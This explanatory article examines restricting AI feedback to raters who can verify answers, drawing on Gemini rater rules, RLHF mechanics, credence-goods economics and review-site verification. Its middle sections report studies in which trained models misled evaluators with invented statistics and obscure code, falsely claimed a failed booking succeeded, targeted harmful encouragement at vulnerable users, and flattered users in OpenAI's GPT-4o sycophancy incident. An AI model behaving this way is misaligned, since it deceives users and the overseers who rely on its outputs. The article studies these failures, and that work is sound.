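# Restricting AI feedback to raters who can verify the answer: what is gained and what is lost

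## What does it mean to take feedback only from people who can check the answer?

Companies that build AI chatbots use human ratings to train the underlying language models and to measure how well those models work. Some ratings come from paid contractors, and others come from users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Many of these people cannot tell whether an answer is right. One remedy is to count only ratings from people who can find out, such as users who acted on the advice and saw the result, or specialists who checked it. This should make each rating more trustworthy, but it also means fewer ratings overall and none for many questions.

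In December 2024, Google stopped letting contractors who rate answers from its chatbot Gemini skip prompts (users' questions or requests) that fell far outside their field. The contractors work for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes both versions of the rule, from internal guidance that TechCrunch had seen. Under the old rule, contractors without "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" were to "please skip this task." The new rule reads, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were now to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the field. They could still skip a prompt only if a large part of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form.

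One contractor objected that the point of skipping a question "was to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better." Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a contractor with no scientific background who could once decline a niche cardiology question but might now have to rate an answer about a rare disease.

Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) prints the full reply from Google spokesperson Shira McNamara. She said that raters also judge style, format and other factors, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help Google measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson also told Engadget that accuracy need not suffer, since contractors rate only what they understand. The company also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a new benchmark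 that tests whether answers are faithful to the material supplied with the question.

Both sides have a case. A person without medical training can see that an answer about heart drugs rambles or ignores half the question, and Google lost that information whenever a rater skipped a prompt and no other rater picked it up. The contractor is right about the medical content if skipped prompts went to someone better qualified, but it is unclear from the reporting whether they did. Google's raters had worked outside their fields before. Bloomberg's reporting on an earlier Google chatbot, quoted in OSnews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked*, describes contractors without specific expertise who assessed answers on medication doses and state laws, with deadlines as short as three minutes.

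### How ratings become training

McNamara's statement is about measurement, but in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known way of training a model on ratings, human judgements change the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the procedure, which starts with a language model that can already follow a user's question.

In the first step, an annotator sees a question and two candidate answers and chooses the better answer. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that collecting many good comparisons is slow and expensive.

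The developers then fit a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings. It gives each answer *y* to a question *x* a numerical score *r*. The standard formula, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) states it, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. When two answers have equal scores, a person is equally likely to prefer either one. When the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance of being preferred, and when they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

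In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them in place of the human raters, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The raters never see most of these answers.

The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. Suppose that 100 people compare two answers about a drug dose, one correct but terse, the other wrong but well laid out. Twenty of them are pharmacists who look the dose up, and 18 of the 20 choose the correct answer. Of the other 80, who cannot check, 60 choose the wrong one because it reads better. The wrong answer wins by 62 votes to 38, and a reward model that fits those votes scores it about 0.5 higher. Training then pushes the language model towards answers like it. If only the pharmacists voted, the reward model would score the correct answer 2.2 higher.

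Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns of over-optimisation, in which a model scores well on the proxy at the expense of what the developers wanted. Developers guard against this with regularisation, such as a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. The penalty limits how far training can move the model in the wrong direction, but it cannot reverse a preference for the wrong answer. How much this matters depends on what a company uses RLHF for. By Lambert's account, RLHF is now one component of training among several, and it largely shapes style and preferences that are hard to quantify. The 80 people who cannot check a dose may be good judges for that purpose.

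*Ground truth* is the fact that makes an answer right or wrong, whether or not anyone has checked it. *Reliability* is how closely a rating agrees with ground truth. An *open rating* is one that anyone may give without having to show that they can check the answer. In the example, 38% of the open ratings agree with ground truth, compared with 90% of the pharmacists' ratings. *Coverage* is the share of questions, users and situations for which usable feedback exists. If the pharmacists have time for only 50 questions out of 1,000, a company that counts only their ratings cuts its coverage of questions from 100% to 5%.

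Whether this restriction helps the company depends on what the other 950 questions are about. If most of them ask for birthday messages, the company has discarded sound ratings, but if most concern medicines, it may be better off without those ratings.

### Who can verify an answer

A *verifying rater* is someone who bases their rating on access to ground truth, through an outcome they observed or a check they carried out. Verifying raters can still make mistakes, as two of the twenty pharmacists did.

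Users who acted on an answer supply *outcome feedback*. For example, someone who followed instructions for fixing a printer can report whether it now works. This feedback costs the company little, but it arrives late and only from people who took the advice and came back to report.

In an *expert check*, a specialist tests an answer against evidence before anyone acts on it. This differs from a specialist saying which answer they like better. A qualification does not guarantee that a check took place, or that the rater was competent to make one. HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025) reports that many of the contractors who refined Google's AI products held advanced degrees, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) finds corporate professionals and recent advanced-degree graduates among the people who train ChatGPT and Gemini. But a doctorate in history does not qualify a rater to check an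 answer about cardiology. Some raters also use AI to do the work. Tech Times' *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts lost their jobs for using AI tools, and that agencies with upwards of 10,000 contractors audit them for such shortcuts. A specialist who pastes in a chatbot's verdict has not made an expert check, even though the company paid for one.

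The remaining kind of rater who can verify an answer has an answer key or a test. A teacher with the solution to an equation can mark an answer without solving it, and a programmer can run code against a unit test, a short program that compares the code's output with the expected result. Developers often replace the person with an automated check. The resulting training signal is called a *verifiable reward*, and Lambert describes training on such rewards as the newest type of training, which improves performance in domains where such checks exist.

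Automatic scores can also be wrong. In the acknowledgements of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers thank two people for pointing out that the automatic metrics for TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, had overstated the gains of their RLHF-trained models. A language model that grades answers without a key is an even weaker check. Google warns that such judges can miss incorrect answers, favour longer ones and react to the order of the options, according to guidance summarised in Lagonsin's *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (2026). Much the same weaknesses lead people to look for raters who can verify answers.

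### Four ways to favour verifying raters

The strictest form of restriction is to exclude everyone else, as some review sites do by accepting reviews only with proof of purchase. Gemini's old rule was a mild version in which contractors excluded themselves, so it relied on them to know the limits of their knowledge.

A company can also keep every rating and label the verified ones. Gemini's contractors must now do the reverse, adding a note to ratings they give without the relevant knowledge. The effect of these notes depends on how Google's analysts use them. Little is lost under the new rule if they exclude the marked ratings when measuring medical accuracy and keep them when measuring readability, but the contractor's objection still applies if they average all the ratings together.

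Weighting gives verified ratings more influence without discarding the rest. In the drug-dose example, the correct answer ties when each pharmacist's vote counts as much as 2.5 ordinary votes, and wins at any higher weight. Choosing the weight is difficult because a company needs to know how much more reliable the pharmacists are, and to measure that it must already have the correct answers to a sample of questions.

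Finally, a company can route each question to someone able to judge it, which is what the contractor thought skipping was for. The 80 people who cannot check a dose then don't have to guess and can rate birthday messages instead. Routing requires a large pool of raters and a record of who knows what. Size may be the smaller obstacle, since Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, puts the number of Google's quality raters in the thousands. If nobody in the pool can judge a question, routing leaves it without feedback, as exclusion does.

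### What acting on an answer can reveal

Users who acted on the advice are by far the largest group of raters who might be able to verify it. How much they can verify depends on the kind of quality in question, which economists have classified. Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods in 1970, and Darby and Karni added credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973).

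A buyer can judge a search quality by inspecting the product before paying, as with clothes. The tone of a chatbot's letter is a search quality, because the user can tell by reading it whether it sounds too cold. A buyer judges an experience quality, such as the taste of a wine, by using the product. Whether a recipe is good is also an experience quality, because the user has to cook the dish to find out. A credence quality, in Darby and Karni's phrase, "cannot be evaluated in normal use." Whether a drug dose is right is a credence quality, because a patient who takes the dose and recovers might have recovered on half of it, or on none.

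Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, explain why people can learn so little from the outcome here. A garage customer can see whether his car runs, but if it does, he cannot tell whether he got the repair he needed or a larger one, since a new engine and a small adjustment both leave him with a working car. Similarly, Winand Emons notes in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* that a patient who has lost a healthy appendix feels as well as one whose appendix had to come out. A bad outcome does not prove that the expert was at fault either, since a wisdom tooth that was sound at the last check-up may still start to hurt without any neglect by the dentist.

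This suggests that users will often notice when AI advice does too little, because the problem is still there, but will seldom notice when it does too much. For example, they may not realise that a course of tablets was unnecessary, or that a phone call would have settled a matter for which they sent a lawyer's letter. A model trained on outcome feedback alone could therefore drift towards excessive remedies and still get good ratings.

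Some experimental evidence suggests that customers' own experience does little to correct such markets. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes a laboratory market with 936 participants, in which sellers learned what each customer needed but customers did not. Letting customers recognise sellers and recall their past dealings with them had little effect on the market's efficiency, whereas requiring sellers to provide a sufficient treatment had a large effect. The parallel with chatbots is loose, because the sellers could profit by cheating and each customer knew only their own history, while an AI company can pool reports from millions of users. Pooled reports would show that a certain piece of advice often fails, but they would not by themselves show that the advice was unnecessary for those who did well.

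Whether something is a credence quality depends on who is judging it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe that a patient with medical training may be able to tell whether a proposed treatment is necessary, and they cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. The figure is only suggestive, because doctors' families may differ from other people in their health or their attitude to surgery, but it fits the idea that patients who can check receive fewer needless operations. When users cannot check a quality themselves, a company that wants verified feedback on it has to use an expert or an answer key.

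Most answers combine several kinds of quality. Someone using a recipe for bottled beans can judge its layout on sight and the taste at dinner, but may not be able to tell whether the boiling time makes the jar safe. A single overall score merges all three, so a verified opinion of the taste can be mistaken for one about safety.

A company also can't rely on asking users which parts they were able to verify. In *Has the web transformed experience goods into search goods?*, Nakayama, Sutcliffe and Wan (2010) compared earlier surveys in which students classified goods and services. In the two surveys that used the same rating scale, only social work, psychotherapy and flu vaccination fell on the credence side of the midpoint. Nakayama and colleagues suggest that consumers find it hard to admit that some things have qualities they cannot know. If so, users will say yes too often when a feedback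 form asks, "Were you able to check this answer?"

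## How far do ordinary helpfulness ratings track accuracy?

Helpfulness ratings may track accuracy while a company only collects them, then stop tracking it once the company trains a model to get higher ratings. People seem to recognise a much better model when they compare finished systems, but they are poor at telling a right answer from a wrong one when they cannot check it. Such training appears to make people worse at this, although the best-known experiment on it has serious flaws.

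### Comparing finished models

In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers to do several tasks with help from a language model and then rate it. The four models, all now outdated, were Davinci, TextDavinci and the smaller TextBabbage, which were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, and Jumbo from AI21 Labs. OpenAI had tuned TextDavinci and TextBabbage to follow instructions.

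In one task, 342 workers took a multiple-choice quiz on subjects such as nutrition and college chemistry, answering half the questions with a model's help and half alone. In another, 350 workers spent about half an hour on one of five crosswords while chatting with a model. The accuracy figures below are for the workers' own final answers.

| Model | Quiz: correct answers with help | Quiz: helpfulness (out of 5) | Crossword: correct letters | Crossword: helpfulness (out of 5) |
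|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 69% | 4.60 | 63% | 3.14 |
| TextBabbage | 52% | 3.84 | 47% | 2.27 |
| Davinci | 48% | 3.52 | 55% | 1.92 |
| Jumbo | 54% | 3.26 | 56% | 2.20 |

People who used TextDavinci got the most right in both the quiz and the crosswords, and they also rated their model most helpful. A company choosing the best of these four models could have relied on the ratings. The ratings were less useful for ranking the other three. In the quiz, Jumbo's users did slightly better than TextBabbage's or Davinci's but rated their model least helpful. In the crosswords, TextBabbage came second for helpfulness and last for accuracy, although the helpfulness scores of the bottom three were too close to separate statistically.

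The crossword ratings seem to track accuracy less well when each puzzle is examined separately. Workers found TextDavinci significantly more helpful than the other models on all five puzzles, but its users filled in significantly more correct letters on only one. On another, its users did worse than other users but were still more likely to rate the model helpful. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model gave wrong answers in confident, fluent language. The ratings did not match the results even though a crossword provides a partial check, since a wrong word often clashes with the letters that cross it.

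The quiz also doesn't prove that people recognised accuracy. Workers found TextDavinci the most fluent model and the easiest to use, so they may have rewarded its style, which happened to go with correct answers. In *IQA-EVAL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) later had GPT-4 take the workers' place in the same kind of quiz with three of the four models. GPT-4 ranked the models in the same order as people had, but rated their helpfulness between 2.1 and 3.7 out of 5, compared with people's ratings of 3.5 to 4.6. It also got more questions right than people did with each model, so it probably needed less help. If knowledgeable people behave in the same way, counting only their ratings would lower the scores more than it would change the ranking.

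More recent evidence comes from Search Arena, a website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous chatbots with web search and vote for the better answer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues collected about 12,600 votes there between March and May 2025 for their paper *Search Arena* (2025). They also compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on a general chat site, where users do not expect the model to search, and hid the citations. Voters had no overall preference. In 544 contests, the search version won 143, lost 156 and tied 245. But users who wanted to look up a fact significantly preferred the search version.

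Nobody checked whether the winning answers were right, though we would expect this result if votes track accuracy. Miroyan and colleagues attribute the preference to precise figures, dates and names, but these look just as precise when they are wrong.

### Judging a single answer

Average ratings can rank models correctly even when individual ratings are unreliable, because random mistakes cancel out over hundreds of answers, though mistakes in the same direction do not. But knowing which model is better overall doesn't much help a rater who has to judge which of two answers about a drug dose is right.

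*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether lay readers can judge individual medical answers. NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians assessed the AI answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. In the main experiment, 96 lay readers each saw ten question-and-answer pairs without knowing who had written the answers.

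Readers called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors'. Their trust ratings followed the same order, at 4.26, 4.06 and 3.85 out of 5. So they rated the more accurate AI answers higher than the less accurate ones, but they accepted most answers of all three kinds and rated the doctors' lowest.

A reader's approval therefore provides very little information about whether an answer is accurate. Suppose that half of a set of AI answers are accurate. If readers accept 95% of the accurate answers and 87% of the inaccurate ones, then 52% of the accepted answers are accurate, which is hardly better than picking answers at random. Rejections are rare but more useful, because 72% of the rejected answers are inaccurate.

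Readers may have been responding to clarity. They reported understanding both kinds of AI answer better than the doctors' answers, which were often clipped or clumsy. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, in which air collects under the skin. The doctor's reply began with a bare "No" and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. GPT-3 wrote that surgery might improve the condition but was not guaranteed to. A reader without medical training cannot tell that GPT-3's smoother reply leaves out the cause and the usual treatment.

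There are reasons to treat these figures with caution. The low-accuracy group included answers that most of the physicians had marked "maybe", so not every answer in the group was wrong. The physicians also knew that they were grading AI answers. When Shekar and colleagues later asked six other physicians to grade AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy, whereas physicians who knew the source marked the AI answers down. Readers may therefore have been right to accept some of the answers in the low-accuracy group. The readers were also only imagining that they were the patient, and someone with the illness might read more carefully or look things up.

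### Citations and length

Search Arena offers a better view of what voters respond to, because its answers come with links that a voter could follow. Miroyan and colleagues took the logistic formula that developers use to fit reward models and added features of the answers, such as length. Each feature gets a coefficient that measures how strongly it is associated with winning votes. A coefficient of 0.3 means that an answer one unit ahead on the study's normalised scale for that feature has a 57% chance of beating an otherwise equal rival.

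Length had a coefficient of 0.33, and the number of citations had one of 0.21. For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model compare each cited web page with the claim it was cited for. Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant citations had one of 0.27, so voters rewarded them almost equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Voters could have opened the links to check the citations, but the votes give little evidence that many did.

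Some of the irrelevant citations led to pages on a related topic, or to pages that said something slightly different from the claim. A voter might value such a link as further reading without taking it as proof. The figures are also correlations, and models that cite many pages may be better in ways that the analysis did not capture. Even so, a company that trained on these votes would reward its model for adding links, with almost no extra reward for links that support the text.

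Voters adjust to the kind of question. Their preference for longer answers was weaker when they wanted to look up a fact, with the coefficient for length falling to 0.16. They also tended to vote against answers that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues attribute this partly to the many questions about current events, for which an encyclopedia is of little use.

To check that people were not voting at random, the researchers had three experts judge 100 of the contests. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement shows only that both preferred the same answer, which could still be wrong. When they disagreed, the user was not necessarily mistaken, since only the user knows what he or she wanted. Only 19% of questions on the site asked for a fact. The rest asked for things like recommendations, analysis or creative writing, where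 accuracy is only part of what makes an answer good.

### Why training can break the link

Suppose raters score answers out of 10. Because they can only partly check the answers, being right adds 2 points on average, and being well argued adds 3. When a company collects answers from existing models, those from better models tend to be both right and well argued, so answers with higher scores also tend to be more accurate.

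Training changes which answers the raters see. If the model can find the right answer, it can gain 2 points by giving it. If it can't, it can gain only the 3 points for good argument, so training will teach it to argue well for wrong answers. The raters judge as they did before, but the wrong answers now score 3 points more and are harder to tell from the right ones.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice. They describe it as a case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. They used two small models with 7 billion parameters each. Llama-2-7B answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments. For each question it chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument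 for its choice. Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs for APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. Both tasks had known right answers, so the researchers could check people's verdicts against them.

The researchers trained the reading model twice, with a different reward model each time. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions. The other was trained on open ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where anyone can compare two anonymous chatbots and vote. For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly written a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests.

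The researchers then asked people to judge answers from before and after training. Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer about a passage was right. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. With the passage or program in front of them, they had access to ground truth but little time to use it.

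The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right.

| | Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Mistaken verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

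Freelancers approved more answers after the model was trained, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. Even before training, the freelancers chose wrongly between two options more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After one of the two training runs, they did worse than guessing.

The answers had become harder to judge, though the evaluators were no less careful. The freelancers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The reading model's invented evidence was now more convincing. In one case it backed a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, which the evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so students fell back on simple tests, which the code often passed. One such program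 passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58% of the full set, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also ran the training with ground truth as the reward, which is close to what a company would get from raters who verified answers without error. The models then gave more correct answers, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the other rewards. But approval rose only slightly or fell. The reading model had learned to pick the right option without learning to explain it, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. Rewarding only correctness left out explanation, which readers need and which the open ratings did reward.

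### What a second look at the experiment found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report problems in the code that the original paper does not mention. The code cut off the stories before passing them to the reading model. When the critics asked GPT-4o to compare the shortened stories with the full ones, it judged that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, not the story.

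Usually, neither the model that answered nor the model that scored it could identify the right answer. In the example above, the 2 points for being right were not available. When the critics reproduced the training, the model ended up choosing the same letter, whether A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original training it had stayed at around 50%. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. It no longer fell as the reward rose, though, so the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning must also have made some difference.

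This result is more favourable to open ratings than the original paper's. The reward model was trained on votes from ordinary Chatbot Arena users, many of whom could not have checked the answers they voted on. Training the answering model against it still raised accuracy by 23 points when the story was available. The information given to the reward model may therefore matter as much as whose ratings it was trained on, but the answering model was also given the story, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

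Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people, so nobody knows whether the repaired training would still have raised the false positive rate. They found milder problems in the programming task, where the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But in another version of their critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. That result, a rise from 29.6% to 47.9%, is therefore the most reliable of the three, though its reward came from two easy tests used in place of a human rater.

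That version also prints a reply from the original researchers, who say that many developers with less computing power than the largest companies cut long texts too. They also say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long document. This is true of some raters, such as the Google contractors with three-minute deadlines. But without the story, the reading experiment tests only what happens when the rater cannot check at all, which is narrower than the paper's claim about standard RLHF.

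### When the raters are the users

The critics do not dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial products, where the feedback came from users rather than paid raters. Unlike paid raters, users give clues about who they are in their conversations, so a model can learn to treat different users differently.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to simulate users who chatted with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained Llama on this feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the cycle several times.

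In one scenario, the user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to respond badly when the model admitted the error, and after training it often claimed that the booking had gone through. A real traveller would eventually find out, but only after their thumbs-up had been counted. The same user could verify the answer a week later, so the problem in cases like this is that the company asks for the rating too early.

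The researchers also simulated therapy-like conversations. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a small group rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to identify its members from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Average ratings would hardly reveal this. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 50 has more than a one-in-three chance of containing none. Standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) also missed the problem.

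Two remedies helped less than the researchers had expected. Mixing in data from safety training did little, even when it made up three quarters of the total. Having another model veto harmful conversations before training worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, however, the trained model stopped lying about the ticket but began to talk users out of travelling, for instance by bringing up the weather.

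These results depend on how Williams and colleagues built their simulated users, some of whom they instructed to reward harmful answers. They concede that one of their four scenarios is unrealistic, and they ran no trials with real people, partly for ethical reasons. The experiment shows what training can do with feedback that rewards harmful answers, but not how many real users would give it.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o to a very large number of real users. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

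The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI says that such feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. The update also made other changes, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that all these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company gives no results for the update without the thumbs data, so outsiders cannot tell how much that data contributed.

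User ratings also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of people on the existing version. The trial users seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good. Some of the company's expert testers, however, had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and now says that was the wrong decision.

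The testers had not checked the answers against evidence, so this case is weak evidence that experts judge answers better than ordinary users do. OpenAI informally calls their work "vibe checks", and they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. They were right this time, but OpenAI has not said how often they have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so it is unclear how far to trust them in general. The company has since promised to let such doubts block a release even when user tests look good, and to test for sycophancy before each launch.

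*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes the researcher Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who goes further and calls it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Thumbs-down data may deserve different treatment. OpenAI writes that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", and readers' rejections in the medical study also carried more information than their approval. A company could use thumbs-down ratings to choose which answers to send to someone who can check them, without rewarding the model for avoiding thumbs-downs.

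## What did review sites gain and lose by requiring proof of purchase?

Review sites had to choose between open and restricted ratings long before AI companies did. If anyone can post a review, a hotel owner can falsely claim that a competitor has bedbugs, so some sites accept reviews only from people who paid for a stay. This rule seems to reduce fake reviews, but it also excludes many honest reviewers, and proof of purchase doesn't show that a customer can judge what they bought.

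### The same hotels on two sites

*Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared reviews of 2,931 American hotels on Expedia and TripAdvisor. Expedia, which sells hotel rooms, accepted a review only from someone who had booked at least one night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months. TripAdvisor let anyone post who ticked a box declaring that they had no link to the hotel and had received no payment. Anyone faking a review on Expedia therefore had to pay for a room by credit card, which also revealed their identity to Expedia.

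The researchers collected the reviews in October 2011. The table gives the averages per hotel.

| | TripAdvisor | Expedia |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reviews | 120 | 42 |
| Rating (out of 5) | 3.52 | 3.95 |
| Share of one- and two-star reviews | 25% | 15% |
| Share of five-star reviews | 31% | 44% |

TripAdvisor's extra low ratings are not necessarily fake. The sites may attract different travellers, and TripAdvisor's may simply be harder to please.

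To tell fake reviews from differences in taste, Mayzlin and colleagues looked at which hotels had the most to gain from cheating. A hotel is a more natural target for fake complaints if it has a competitor within half a kilometre. That competitor has less reason to cheat if its owner has many hotels, because a fake review helps only one of them, while a scandal can hurt them all. When an executive at the Clare Inn in Ireland solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor also removed reviews of other hotels in the same group.

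The researchers' model expresses this as a formula for the effort *e* that a hotel puts into faking praise for itself:

e = p / (2δt)

Here *p* is the hotel's price, *t* measures how strongly customers prefer one hotel for reasons other than quality, and *δ* is the damage the hotel suffers if someone exposes its fake reviews. Doubling that damage halves the amount of faking. A similar formula covers fake negative reviews of a competitor. An independent hotel with a small owner would suffer the least damage from exposure, so it should fake the most.

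For each hotel, the researchers subtracted the share of low ratings on Expedia from the share on TripAdvisor, then compared this gap across hotels. Suppose isolated hotels have 23% low ratings on TripAdvisor and 15% on Expedia, a gap of 8 points, and hotels with a small independent rival nearby have 30% and 17%, a gap of 13 points. The extra 5 points can't be due to TripAdvisor's users being harsher, because they rated both groups, or to the second group being worse, because Expedia's guests would have noticed that too.

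The actual estimate was 4.7 points, or about six extra one- and two-star reviews for a hotel with 120 reviews on TripAdvisor. A neighbour whose owner held several hotels reduced the gap by 2.5 points. Hotels also seemed to post favourable reviews of themselves. Out of 120 TripAdvisor reviews, independent hotels with a small owner had about seven more five-star reviews than chain hotels with a large owner.

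The evidence that hotels attack their neighbours in reviews is stronger than the evidence that they praise themselves. Independent hotels' extra five-star reviews on TripAdvisor might only mean that its users like such hotels more than Expedia's users do. When the researchers took account of each hotel's age, class, location and facilities, the estimated effects on five-star reviews fell by about half. When they also allowed for preferences between the big chains, the effect for independent hotels was no longer statistically significant. The results for low ratings hardly changed with that last adjustment. It is also hard to see why TripAdvisor's users in particular would mark a hotel down because a neighbouring hotel's owner has only one property, since guests rarely know that. A comparison with Orbitz, another booking site, gave similar results, though some of the effects were smaller.

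The researchers never observed a fake review directly, and their method misses any faking that all hotels do equally. They still conclude that verification limits fake reviews but leaves far fewer reviews overall. The rule probably doesn't explain the whole difference between TripAdvisor's 120 reviews and Expedia's 42, since TripAdvisor was mainly a review site and Expedia mainly sold travel. But a site that went from 120 reviews to 42 to remove six fakes would also lose at least 72 honest reviews. The six fakes could still noticeably distort a hotel's rating because they all move it in the same direction. If they gave one star each and the other 114 reviews averaged 3.5, they would lower the rating by about an eighth of a star.

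### Steam's restricted score

The losses are more directly visible on Steam, Valve's online shop for computer games, because Valve changed the rule on a single site. Steam scores each game by the percentage of its reviews that are positive. Players can buy a game on Steam or activate it there with a key, a code that developers give away or sell elsewhere. Valve (2016) announced on September 12 that the score would no longer count reviews by players who had used a key.

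Valve said most manipulation of scores involved free keys. Some developers used them on their own extra accounts, and some organisations sold positive reviews. For at least 160 titles, reviews from key users were positive substantially more often than reviews from people who had bought the game on Steam. Valve acknowledged that such a gap could be innocent, since people who fund a game before its release tend to be enthusiasts. But in many cases it found batches of duplicate reviews or accounts linked to the developer. It banned the false reviews it found but said genuine and fake ones were becoming harder to tell apart.

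The new rule moved about 14% of games into a different score category, some up and some down. Most of these games had been close to a boundary, such as the one between 69% and 70% positive. About 200 games with only one or two reviews lost their score until someone who had bought the game on Steam reviewed it.

Many of the excluded players were genuine customers. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Devs Concerned As Steam Makes Big Adjustment To Player Reviews* lists people who had backed a game on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter or bought it from its developer or another shop, such as Humble or Itch. Kotaku Australia collected complaints from developers. Rob Fearon lost 40 of about 120 reviews for one game, although its rating stayed at "very positive". Simon Roth said he had more than 16,000 customers from crowdfunding and direct sales whose reviews could never count.

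The fullest figures come from Slitherine, a publisher that often sells its games on its own website first and gives those buyers a Steam key. GamesIndustry.biz's *Valve relents on Steam key reviews* reports that 18 of its 45 games on Steam lost counted reviews, and *Last Days of Old Earth* lost 64% of them. But most scores hardly changed. The score of *Wars of Napoleon*, which lost 43% of its reviews, fell by 19%, and no other game's score changed by more than 7%. About as many scores rose as fell, and the scores of games with many reviews stayed almost the same.

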